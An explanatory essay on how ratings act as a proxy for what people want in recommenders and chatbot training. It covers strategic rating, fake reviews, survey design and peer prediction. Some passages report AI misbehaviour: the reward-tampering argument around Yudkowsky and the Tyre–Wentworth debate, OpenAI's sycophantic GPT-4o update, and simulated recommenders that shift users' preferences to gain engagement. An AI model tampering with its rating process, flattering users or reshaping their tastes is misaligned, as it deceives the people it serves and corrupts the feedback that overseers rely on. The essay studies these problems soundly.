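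Ratings can reflect everything a member values and still mislead the platform if they give those things the wrong weights. Suppose a member's utility is twice a film's enjoyment plus its seriousness, but their ratings follow enjoyment plus twice the seriousness. A comedy with 5 for enjoyment and 1 for seriousness has a utility of 11 and a predicted rating of 7. A documentary with 2 and 4 has a utility of 8 and a predicted rating of 10, so the platform recommends the documentary first. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that wrong weights can lead to the worst of the outcomes in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. They also show that such a proxy can't lead to an outcome that is worse in every respect than another available one. The platform would therefore never recommend a film that was both less enjoyable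 and less serious than another in its catalogue.

### Is a roughly accurate rating good enough?

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much biases in those ratings matter. In a common method, people score a system's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the system to produce answers with high predicted scores. The reward model does much the same job as a recommender's r̂.

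Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that a model that learns to predict ratings well will also learn these errors, and that an AI that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre doubts that a slightly inaccurate reward model would be catastrophic. He thinks people would lose some value where the model was wrong, but a huge number of varied examples might still specify everything that matters.

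Wentworth agrees that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. For example, a theme park visitor spends 95% of the day queuing, but the queues make up only about 30% of what they remember. For an AI, the larger worry is that training rewards high ratings even where they differ from what people want. The system may therefore learn to pursue the ratings themselves, and a powerful one could tamper with the rating process to get them. Tyre replies that training would also punish such behaviour and might instil a real aversion to harming people. By the end, Tyre finds the argument plausible but is wary of any firm prediction about what very advanced AI will be like.

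Tyre also offers an everyday counterexample, meant to show that an ordinary approximation can fail without any strange situations. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read each day and drifted towards lighter, faster books. But page counts greatly overrate easy books, so they were never roughly right across all books.

Much of the disagreement arises because "roughly accurate" can mean either that every error is small or that the average error is small. If every error is smaller than ε, the loss can't exceed 2ε, however hard the system optimises. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. In the example with one badly overrated film, the average error was only 0.05 standard deviations, but the platform still picked the wrong film nearly every time.

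Cross and colleagues prove a more extreme version of this. They show that some proxy can meet the accuracy standard and still give its highest score to the worst possible outcome, no matter how small the permitted error is or how rarely a proxy may exceed it. They construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike at that outcome. The proof shows only that such proxies exist. The researchers call their construction unnatural and expect most natural proxies that meet a strict standard to serve people well. It is not yet known how often training produces a dangerous one.

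A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's discussion adds that selecting for a high score can keep increasing true utility if utility has heavier tails than the score's error. Another commenter objects to treating a score as true utility plus an error, because score and utility may be unrelated in unfamiliar situations.

The disagreement also depends on how much the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy with little information can improve on the present situation. A film recommender has limited capabilities. It can't invent options or interfere with the people who rate, and its worst mistake is recommending a film that someone doesn't enjoy. Yudkowsky's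 conclusion doesn't apply to it, but the point about errors does, because a recommender that predicts ratings perfectly also reproduces every bias in them.

### When following ratings is harmless

Optimising a measure doesn't always go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that the effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment. For a recommender with a fixed catalogue, choosing the top rating costs the user nothing if any of these holds:

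- The ratings put items in the same order as private utility, even if the numbers themselves are wrong.
- The best item is ahead of every other by more than twice the largest error.
- Whatever the ratings leave out is equally good for every item, or gets better along with the ratings.

A user may still benefit when none of these holds. If the prediction errors are moderate, independent and normally distributed, the item with the highest predicted rating is worse than the best item but much better than a random one.

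A platform that suspects its ratings contain a few large errors can also pick at random from the top few per cent of options instead of always taking the highest. Systems that choose this way are called quantilizers, an idea from Jessica Taylor, and Cross and colleagues suggest AI designs based on them. With one badly overrated film in 100, picking at random from the top ten would raise the average utility of the recommendation from about 0 to about 1.6, because the bad film would come up only one time in ten. With moderate, normally distributed errors, it would lower the average from about 2.0 to 1.4. Whether this method helps therefore depends on what kind of errors the ratings contain, which the platform can't tell from the ratings alone.

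Another approach is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whichever attributes matter most and least at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best outcome if the agent leaves everything else unchanged. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, and that someone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests optimising until things start getting worse and then stopping. Even this requires some sign of how people's private utility is changing. In the table for the content recommender, the proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1, so a platform that watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop.

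## What changes once ratings become the target?

A platform that recommends the items with the highest predicted ratings can go wrong even if nobody reacts to it, and in practice people do react. Users press "like" to get more of something, or ignore songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many of them, and sellers buy five-star reviews. The platform also shifts the ratings it learns from by displaying scores. In simulations, a recommender that plans ahead gets more engagement by changing what people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It had trained the update partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

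### Rating to get better recommendations

People can rate an item to show how much they liked it or to influence what they get next, and these aims sometimes call for different scores. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people rate to influence what they get next. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, told another that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song, and told a third nothing new. The player chose all the songs at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

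People who thought likes counted liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted. The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. That half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, made 3.0 more skips within a song's first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system faster.

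Some of the first result may be compliance, since people who have just read about likes may press "like" more. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group pressed the buttons less than the group that was told nothing new, even though the listening-time group's instructions never mentioned the buttons. But if people were mainly trying to steer their recommendations, the information should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations. It didn't, which the researchers call surprising. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence of steering, because those participants changed several kinds of behaviour that nobody had mentioned to them.

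The experiment counted likes but didn't compare them with how much participants enjoyed the content, so the extra likes may all have been sincere. In a survey afterwards, though, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence what real platforms show them. Some ignore content they like because they don't want to see too much of it, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

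Insincere ratings can serve a user well until the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose a user would honestly give most comedies four stars but wants to see only a few. The algorithm fills the page with any genre the user rates that highly, so the user gives comedies two stars and gets about the right number. The platform then switches to an algorithm that limits each genre to three of every ten recommendations. Honest ratings would now work well, but because of the old two-star ratings, the new algorithm shows no comedies.

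*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) proves a general version of this. If the algorithm stays fixed and the user and the platform want similar enough things, strategic behaviour can help the platform too, by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But strategic behaviour also makes data collected under one algorithm an unreliable guide to what the user would do under another. Considering a wider range of user models, which normally improves the platform's predictions, can then make the platform worse off.

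A platform might respond by switching to a signal that people don't think to manipulate, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues warn that users will learn about that too and trust the platform less. They would rather platforms give people no reason to manipulate their signals, for example by offering a choice of algorithms and a direct way to complain about recommendations.

### Why unusual tastes make steering costly

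*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a new user whose preferences the platform doesn't know yet. During an opening phase, the platform shows a mixture of videos and records what the user watches. It then picks one kind to recommend. The user gains 1 from watching a video they like and loses 1 from watching one they dislike.

In their main example there are three kinds of video: the majority's favourites, mainstream videos that nearly everyone likes, and niche videos that only a minority likes. The platform goes on to recommend niche videos to anyone who has watched one, and to anyone who has watched nothing of the other two kinds. Everyone else gets the majority's favourites. Suppose a minority viewer likes 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of niche videos and none of the majority's favourites. With later recommendations worth 1.8 if they are niche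 and nothing otherwise, the model gives:

| What the viewer watches at first | Enjoyment at first | Chance of niche recommendations later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything they like | 0.60 | 81% | 2.05 |
| Only the niche videos they like | 0.30 | 100% | 2.10 |

When viewers with minority tastes watch everything they like, the platform sometimes records a mainstream video and no niche one, and classifies them as part of the majority. To avoid this, they are better off skipping some mainstream videos they would have enjoyed. Majority viewers don't have this problem and can watch what they like.

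Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority viewers will also watch niche videos they dislike. That doesn't follow from the platform's rule in this example, because someone who has skipped everything else gets niche recommendations anyway. But some people do behave like this. In Haupt and colleagues' survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% said they do things to shape their feed. One described liking videos they didn't enjoy to see more of the same kind.

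In the model, viewers who exaggerate their tastes can also harm others like them. The platform comes to expect exaggerated behaviour from the whole group, so it is more likely to misjudge a member who behaves naturally. All this happens even though the model assumes that the platform's interests match its users' exactly.

Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies. The platform can assume that minorities are larger than they appear in its data. It can promise to ignore certain viewing, as an automatic incognito mode would. Or it can start new users on videos that they are likely to enjoy and that also reveal differences in taste. The researchers also think likes and similar buttons are easier to interpret than viewing, because users don't have to give up a good video to press one. But this also makes buttons an easy way to steer recommendations. When someone presses like to get more of the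 same, the platform can use that as an instruction, but it would be wrong to treat it as a record of enjoyment.

### Rating for other people's benefit

Because collaborative filtering uses one person's ratings to predict another's, people can also rate to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. On TikTok, for instance, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors.

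In one model, the platform keeps only the strongest patterns in the rating matrix, as matrix factorisation does. Suppose 100 mainstream readers give a popular book 5, four niche readers give a niche book 5, and each group gives the other's book 0. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is then the score times the square root of the number of readers, which is 5 × √100 = 50 for the popular book and 5 × √4 = 10 for the niche one. If the platform can learn only patterns stronger than 15, it retains nothing about the niche readers' taste and recommends the popular book to them.

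Now some mainstream readers start giving the niche book points it doesn't deserve from them:

| Campaign | Strength of the weaker pattern | What niche readers get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Popular book |
| 50 readers give the niche book 2 | 13.8 | Popular book |
| 50 readers give it 3 | 17.2 | Niche book |
| All 100 readers give it 3 | 8.5 | Popular book |

When 50 mainstream readers give the niche book a 3, the campaign works without making their own recommendations worse, since they still rate the popular book higher. If they gave the niche book more than 5, the platform would start recommending it to them as well. The campaign also fails if every mainstream reader joins in, because liking the niche book then looks almost the same in the ratings as liking the popular one, so the platform can no longer detect that anyone prefers it.

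Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign of the right size improves some recommendations without making any worse. The platform also gains accuracy and total engagement, even though the readers may see the campaign as a protest. The result depends on mainstream readers knowing roughly what the minority wants and how much to exaggerate.

They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick two of four new young-adult books for each reader. Without a campaign, the model picked books by ten little-known authors for only 7% to 58% of the readers who had wanted them, depending on the author. The researchers then altered the training data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added one of the ten authors' new books to their shelf and interacted with some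 of the authors' older ones. The range rose to 90–100%, and accuracy across all readers hardly changed.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. Each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test, and 80% is a very high turnout for a campaign. A model that had learned to recommend the ten authors to everyone would also have done well with those readers. Its overall accuracy would barely drop if the ten authors' books seldom appeared among the wrong options for other people.

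Up-rating helps when the participants are right about what other people are missing. But it works just as well for a group that is wrong, or for a seller with 50 fake accounts, and the platform receives the same ratings in each case.

### Training on ratings the screen has moved

Platforms influence ratings even when nobody intends it. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues reviewed, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each one-star change in the displayed prediction, so a platform that trains on ratings is training partly on its own earlier predictions.

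Suppose viewers who saw no prediction would give film A 3.0 stars and film B 3.6, but the platform predicts 4.0 for A and 3.2 for B. The platform shows its prediction next to whichever film it recommends, and before each new round it replaces that prediction with the average of the film's latest ratings.

1. In the first round the platform recommends A. Viewers see 4.0 and post 3 + 0.35 × (4.0 − 3) = 3.35 on average.
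2. In the second round A's prediction is 3.35, still above B's 3.2, so the platform recommends A again. Viewers post 3 + 0.35 × (3.35 − 3) = 3.12.

A's prediction fell below B's only in the third round, when it was 3.12. Without the pull, A's first ratings would have averaged 3.0, and the platform would have switched to B a round earlier. Nobody watched B in the meantime, so no new ratings corrected its prediction.

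In this example, the loop delays the correction but doesn't make the error grow, because only 35% of the error carries over from each round to the next. The delay is longer if the platform gives old evidence some weight. If each new prediction is halfway between the old one and the latest ratings, A stays on top for five rounds, compared with three without the pull.

A platform that inflates its displayed scores creates a lasting error in its predictions. If it always shows half a star more than it predicts, the prediction error settles at 0.35 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.27 stars, and the displayed score is 0.77 stars too high. These figures assume that displayed scores pull ratings equally strongly every time. The experiments mostly measured this pull for a single rating, so the effect could be weaker in practice if people learn to distrust the predictions.

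An early error in the average rating can last much longer when later buyers are influenced by that average. Suppose a seller's friend posts the first rating of a three-star product and gives it five. If each later buyer would have given it three but moves 35% of the way towards the current average, the average is still about 0.5 stars too high after ten ratings and 0.11 after a hundred. If later buyers ignored the average, the errors would be 0.2 and 0.02. One false early review can therefore distort the average in the long run as much as several later ones.

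### Buying the score

A seller can raise a rating by making a better product, which also helps buyers, but many sellers find it cheaper to manipulate the rating directly. A product with 40 honest ratings that average 3.5 needs 20 bought five-star ratings to reach 4.0. In matrix factorisation, those ratings raise the item bias, which raises the predicted rating for every user, whatever their taste. Reputation inflation makes honest scores look poor, which gives sellers more reason to manipulate them.

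*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers on Amazon and businesses on Google Maps ask for five-star reviews in Facebook groups and offer free products or commissions in return. Specialised websites organise the work on a larger scale, using people or bots.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), researchers collected data by hand from private groups where Amazon sellers buy reviews, then tracked the products' ratings, sales rank, prices and advertising. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had high average ratings and plenty of reviews. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in both the average rating and the number of reviews. An earlier draft reported that the effect disappeared after about a month, and that when sellers stopped buying, average ratings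 fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many customers felt misled.

If sellers buy reviews while they are also advertising, sales might have risen without the reviews. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, and concluded that manipulated ratings have a large causal effect on sales. A short-lived boost in ratings may therefore be worth paying for, especially since a platform that ranks by sales could keep promoting the product after its rating drops.

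Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, removed 7.8 million fake reviews and said that more than one in ten of the reviews it received last year were fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That count covers only the fakes it recognised. Writing convincing fakes has become easier. In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator accused one provider of supplying about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and reviewers paid through the messaging app Telegram, as AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports. Clients had a dashboard for managing their ratings.

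In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has since 2024 specifically banned fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by insiders, the suppression of negative reviews, and rewards that depend on what a review says. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The agency can seek these penalties directly in federal court, as National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains.

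The FTC was slow to start enforcing its Consumer Reviews Rule, first sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). It has since gone to court, seeking civil penalties under the rule from a company called Premium Home Service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority now also enforces consumer law directly. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that it has imposed fines of over £11.8 million since April 2026, though that total covers consumer law in general.

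The American ban on rewards for reviews applies only when the reward depends on the review's sentiment, so it doesn't cover a seller who pays the same amount for any review, good or bad. Such payments still reduced negative ratings in Cabral and Li's experiment, so even perfect enforcement of the ban would leave some ratings inflated by payment.

Creators can also try to raise their scores without breaking any rules. Cen and colleagues cite several studies in which creators change what they post, and how often, in response to recommendation algorithms. These changes are good for users if they lead to better videos, but Goodhart's law applies if creators merely supply more of whatever the algorithm measures.

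### Changing what people like

A platform can also raise future ratings by changing its users' tastes. Suppose a member would give dramas 3.5 stars and thrillers 3.0, but after watching ten thrillers would give thrillers 4.5. Over 20 nights, a recommender that picks whichever genre the member would rate higher that night shows only dramas and gets 20 × 3.5 = 70 stars. One that maximizes the 20-night total shows only thrillers and gets 10 × 3.0 + 10 × 4.5 = 75. The member would have given those thrillers only 60 stars if their tastes hadn't changed. Every rating was honest, so measuring the member's current opinions more accurately wouldn't reveal a problem.

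In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this in simulation, where they could see users' preferences directly. Their simulated users choose items that fit their current preferences and gradually adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

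One study compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement with the next item, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole period. It then scored the items users had chosen against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
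|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its choices were slightly worse than nothing when judged by users' starting preferences. The short-sighted one also shifted preferences, though less, so making a recommender short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem.

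For the third recommender, Carroll and colleagues added the last two scores to the training objective. As expected, it did much better on those scores. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the unrestricted planner's but only 8% lower than the short-sighted recommender's.

A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but made the unrestricted planner look less harmful than it was. Measured by users' starting preferences, the planner's estimated score was 1.28, while its actual score was −0.08. A platform that relied on such a model might notice a shift and still underestimate how serious it was.

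The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that a recommender can learn to act on it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation. They say nobody has yet measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice.

Harmful shifts are also hard to identify. Someone who learns to love documentaries may be glad of it, but a penalty for departing from their starting preferences would count against the recommender that suggested the documentaries. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard, because they shape people's tastes too. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalties would discourage some harmless changes, and treat a large departure from either standard as a reason to investigate.

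### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using training based partly on users' approval. OpenAI reported that the new version was unintentionally sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the result. The update it describes added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because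 users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' response. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

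OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A fuller account days later, on 2 May, names the thumbs signal as a possible cause but calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes that had looked beneficial separately might have caused the problem in combination. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch for it even when user trials look good.

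A later book experiment by Fedorova and colleagues points to another weakness of language models trained on user data. The researchers altered records of which books some users had shelved or interacted with, and this changed what the model recommended to other people. They call this a kind of collective "alignment hacking", though they did not alter ratings of a chatbot's answers.

The measurement failed much as it does with recommenders. A sincere thumbs-up may still be a poor guide to whether an answer was good for the user, just as a rating can reflect enjoyment but not later endorsement. The user trial couldn't reveal this because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the training, and the Netflix Prize had a similar limitation.

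A film recommender can only choose from existing films, while a chatbot writes new answers, so training can push it towards writing flattery. When people rate an answer about their own plans or quarrels, they are also partly rating how it treats them. Film ratings mostly lack this bias, because a film can't agree with the person rating it. And because OpenAI pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train one model, one group's liking for flattery could change the answers everyone got, whereas a recommender can give different people different lists.

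The episode is weaker evidence for the kind of preference shift Carroll and colleagues simulated. OpenAI says training rewarded individual responses, and its account doesn't suggest that the model learned to change people so that they would approve more later. Rewarding agreeable answers one at a time would be enough to produce the flattery.

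## Can a platform ask about private preferences more directly?

The thumbs ratings that OpenAI trained on came from whichever users chose to give them. A platform can instead choose whom to ask, what to ask about and how to word the question. Facebook shows a short survey to randomly chosen viewers of its videos and ranks videos partly by the answers. Clients of a freelance marketplace gave far fewer top ratings when the scale used words instead of numbers. Economists have designed payments that, in theory, make honesty the best strategy. Since late 2025, some Instagram and Threads users have been able to describe what they want in ordinary language. These methods can help with problems caused by who answers and how people use the scale, but they help much less with differences in what people take the question to mean.

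### A survey in the feed

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses survey answers to rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. It had previously inferred people's interests from engagement signals and rules of thumb. The new system works like this:

1. Every day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The viewer answers on a scale from 1 to 5.
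2. Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who replied, much as inverse propensity weighting does for ratings.
3. It reduces each answer to yes or no, which removes some of the noise.
4. It trains a small model to predict a yes. The model's inputs include predictions that the main ranking system already makes about each viewer and video, so a few thousand answers a day can inform the rankings of people who have never seen the survey.
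5. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with a low one move down. The predictions also help to choose which videos to consider in the first place.

Meta compared the model with its old rules by checking both against survey answers. Precision, the share of videos picked as matches that viewers agreed were matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all matching videos that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Overall accuracy went from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests, which gives roughly these counts:

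| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and a match | 178 | 260 |
| Picked, but not a match | 191 | 151 |
| A match, but not picked | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were a weak baseline. They were right slightly less often than answering "no match" for every video, which would have been right about 61% of the time. They also weren't star ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that surveys predict private utility better than ratings do.

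Meta reported that in a live test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey results have the same weakness as the Netflix Prize, because Meta trained the system on one set of answers and judged it partly by more answers to the same question. Meta also counted user retention as a measure of success, so a version that left people more satisfied but less inclined to return could have looked like a failure.

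The survey deals with part of the selection problem by reaching people who would never press a button unprompted. Respondents also have less reason to shade their answers, because there is no public score for other users to react to. But many people ignore surveys, and weighting corrects only for differences that Meta can observe. The survey also covers only videos that the recommender showed, so it can't measure how much someone would have liked the rest. And a video can match someone's interests without being enjoyable. A person who follows politics closely might truthfully say that an infuriating clip matches their interests a great deal.

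Survey answers are also scarce compared with clicks. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes another short-video service, where behaviour data easily overwhelmed the survey answers. Its designers kept what the model learns from questionnaires in a small, separate set of parameters, and report that satisfaction improved in live tests. *USM* (2024) describes a survey-trained model that corrects for bias in the survey. After it launched, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These changes are small but more convincing than higher survey scores would be, because people reported and disliked videos without being asked.

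### Will you come back for more?

The wording of a survey question determines what the platform optimises. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions. They collected answers in 18 countries and tested whether each question helped predict if a viewer would return the next day. The baseline model already included the viewer's activity over the past 28 days, their activity that day and their reaction to the video.

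| Information added to the baseline | Answers collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| How likely the viewer is to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| How well the video matches the viewer's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For people with little history on the platform, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

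Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would say they were likely to return. If the predicted chance was above 0.76, the video got a boost. Below 0.38 it moved down, and in between the ranking stayed as it was. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra sessions in 10,000. Likes rose by 0.17%, reported content fell by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. (The paper calls these percentage points, but sessions per user isn't a percentage, so they are presumably relative changes.)

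A question that asks users to forecast their behavior may serve the platform without revealing what users want, because people can forecast habits they would rather not have. A party guest who hopes the host won't refill the chip bowl could truthfully say they are very likely to eat more chips. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time comes closer to measuring what the viewer would later endorse, but the answers did not improve predictions of who would return. A company that keeps only the questions that predict return would therefore drop this one, even though it might have shown when people come back to things they regret.

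The two questions don't conflict much on average. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, likelihood of returning and time well spent had a correlation of 0.63. The fall in reports and "not interested" clicks also suggests that viewers liked the new ranking somewhat better. So the return question probably measures partly what users and the platform both want, and partly what only the platform wants. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day visits and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value to users.

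The Reels system is based on the question about interests, and Meta says the system improved retention. This can be consistent with the table. One answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether someone will open the app tomorrow, but choosing hundreds of videos slightly better may still bring more people back.

### Words instead of stars

Five stars has come to mean "fine" on many sites, so a platform might get more information by spelling out what each score means. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a trial on the same freelance marketplace where public scores had inflated badly. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, most clients who closed a job saw an extra private question. The marketplace assigned the question's wording at random, and 66,755 clients submitted feedback.

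| Scale | Answers, from worst to best | Average, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | Terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal, best possible | 3.65 |
| Against others the client had hired | Worst, below average, average, above average, well above average, best | 3.76 |
| Against expectations | Much worse, worse, about the same, better, far better, beyond anything expected | 3.34 |

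On the numerical scale, 80.6% of answers were fives, while on the worded scales at most 35.8% were the top answer. Garg and Johari attribute the difference to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. A client can give a mediocre freelancer five stars without feeling that they have lied, because everyone does it, but calling the same person the best they've ever hired would be plainly false.

One group also read that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Their answers averaged 3.78, compared with 3.76 for clients who answered the same question without the reassurance. This suggests that clients give generous scores partly out of convention, not only out of kindness. However, the question was already among the private ones, so many clients may have assumed that their answers wouldn't hurt the freelancer.

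To find out whether the worded answers were more informative as well as lower, the researchers looked at who got rehired. Freelancers who received a five were 1.18 times as likely as average to work for the same client again during the trial. Those whom clients called the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely.

That comparison overstates the words' advantage over the numbers. About 80.6% of freelancers get a five, so their rehire rate can't be more than 1 ÷ 0.806, or 1.24, times the average, even if clients never rehire anyone else. The numerical scale came close to that limit because clients almost never rehired anyone to whom they had given less than five. So the numbers separated acceptable work from unacceptable work quite well. The words added a way to tell good freelancers from excellent ones, which a platform needs if it wants to put the best first.

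The improvement might fade. Among clients who submitted at least ten ratings, the trend implied a rise of up to a full point after 100 ratings. However, average scores on the worded scales showed no discernible rise in 90 days, whereas scores on the marketplace's new numerical scale in 2007 had risen by about 0.3 stars in three months. Scores also depended on the order of the answers, because people tended to pick whichever came first. When the marketplace shuffled the answers that compare freelancers with others hired, the average fell from 3.76 to 3.46.

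Descriptive answers could spread out film scores that bunch at the top, and asking people to compare a film with others they have seen would correct for raters who are generous to every film. Wording can also separate the meanings of "want". A site could ask "Did you enjoy it?" on the night and "Are you glad you watched it?" a month later. But better wording doesn't correct for who chooses to answer, and people who want to seem serious can overrate a documentary that bored them in words as easily as in stars.

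### Paying for honesty

Payments could give people a reason to tell the truth, but nobody can check an opinion against the facts. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes checking each person's report against someone else's, a method it calls peer prediction.

Suppose a new kettle is equally likely to be a good model or a poor one. A good model pleases 85% of its buyers and a poor one 45%. If one buyer is disappointed, the model is more likely to be poor, but by Bayes' rule there is still a 54% chance that another buyer was pleased. If the platform paid buyers for agreeing with each other, the disappointed buyer would do best by claiming to be pleased.

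Peer prediction treats each buyer's report as a forecast of another buyer's report. The platform calculates a 54% chance that the other buyer was pleased if the first reports disappointment, and a 71% chance if the first reports being pleased. It then pays the first buyer according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. These scores are negative, but the platform can add a constant to make the payments positive.

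| The disappointed buyer reports | Score if the other was pleased (54%) | Score if the other was disappointed (46%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Pleased | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

A buyer does best on average by being honest, because the expected logarithmic score is highest when the forecast matches what the buyer believes. This holds only if the other buyer is honest too.

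The platform has to know the 85% and the 45% in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes that requirement by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

log(share of people who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the shares people predicted)

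An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. The disappointed buyer expects 46% of others to be disappointed too, but knows that pleased buyers will predict only 29%. The buyer therefore expects the average prediction to be below 46%, which would make "disappointed" more common than predicted. If there are many buyers and the others all reason correctly and answer honestly, this buyer would score about 0.15 on average by telling the truth and about −0.19 by falsely answering "pleased".

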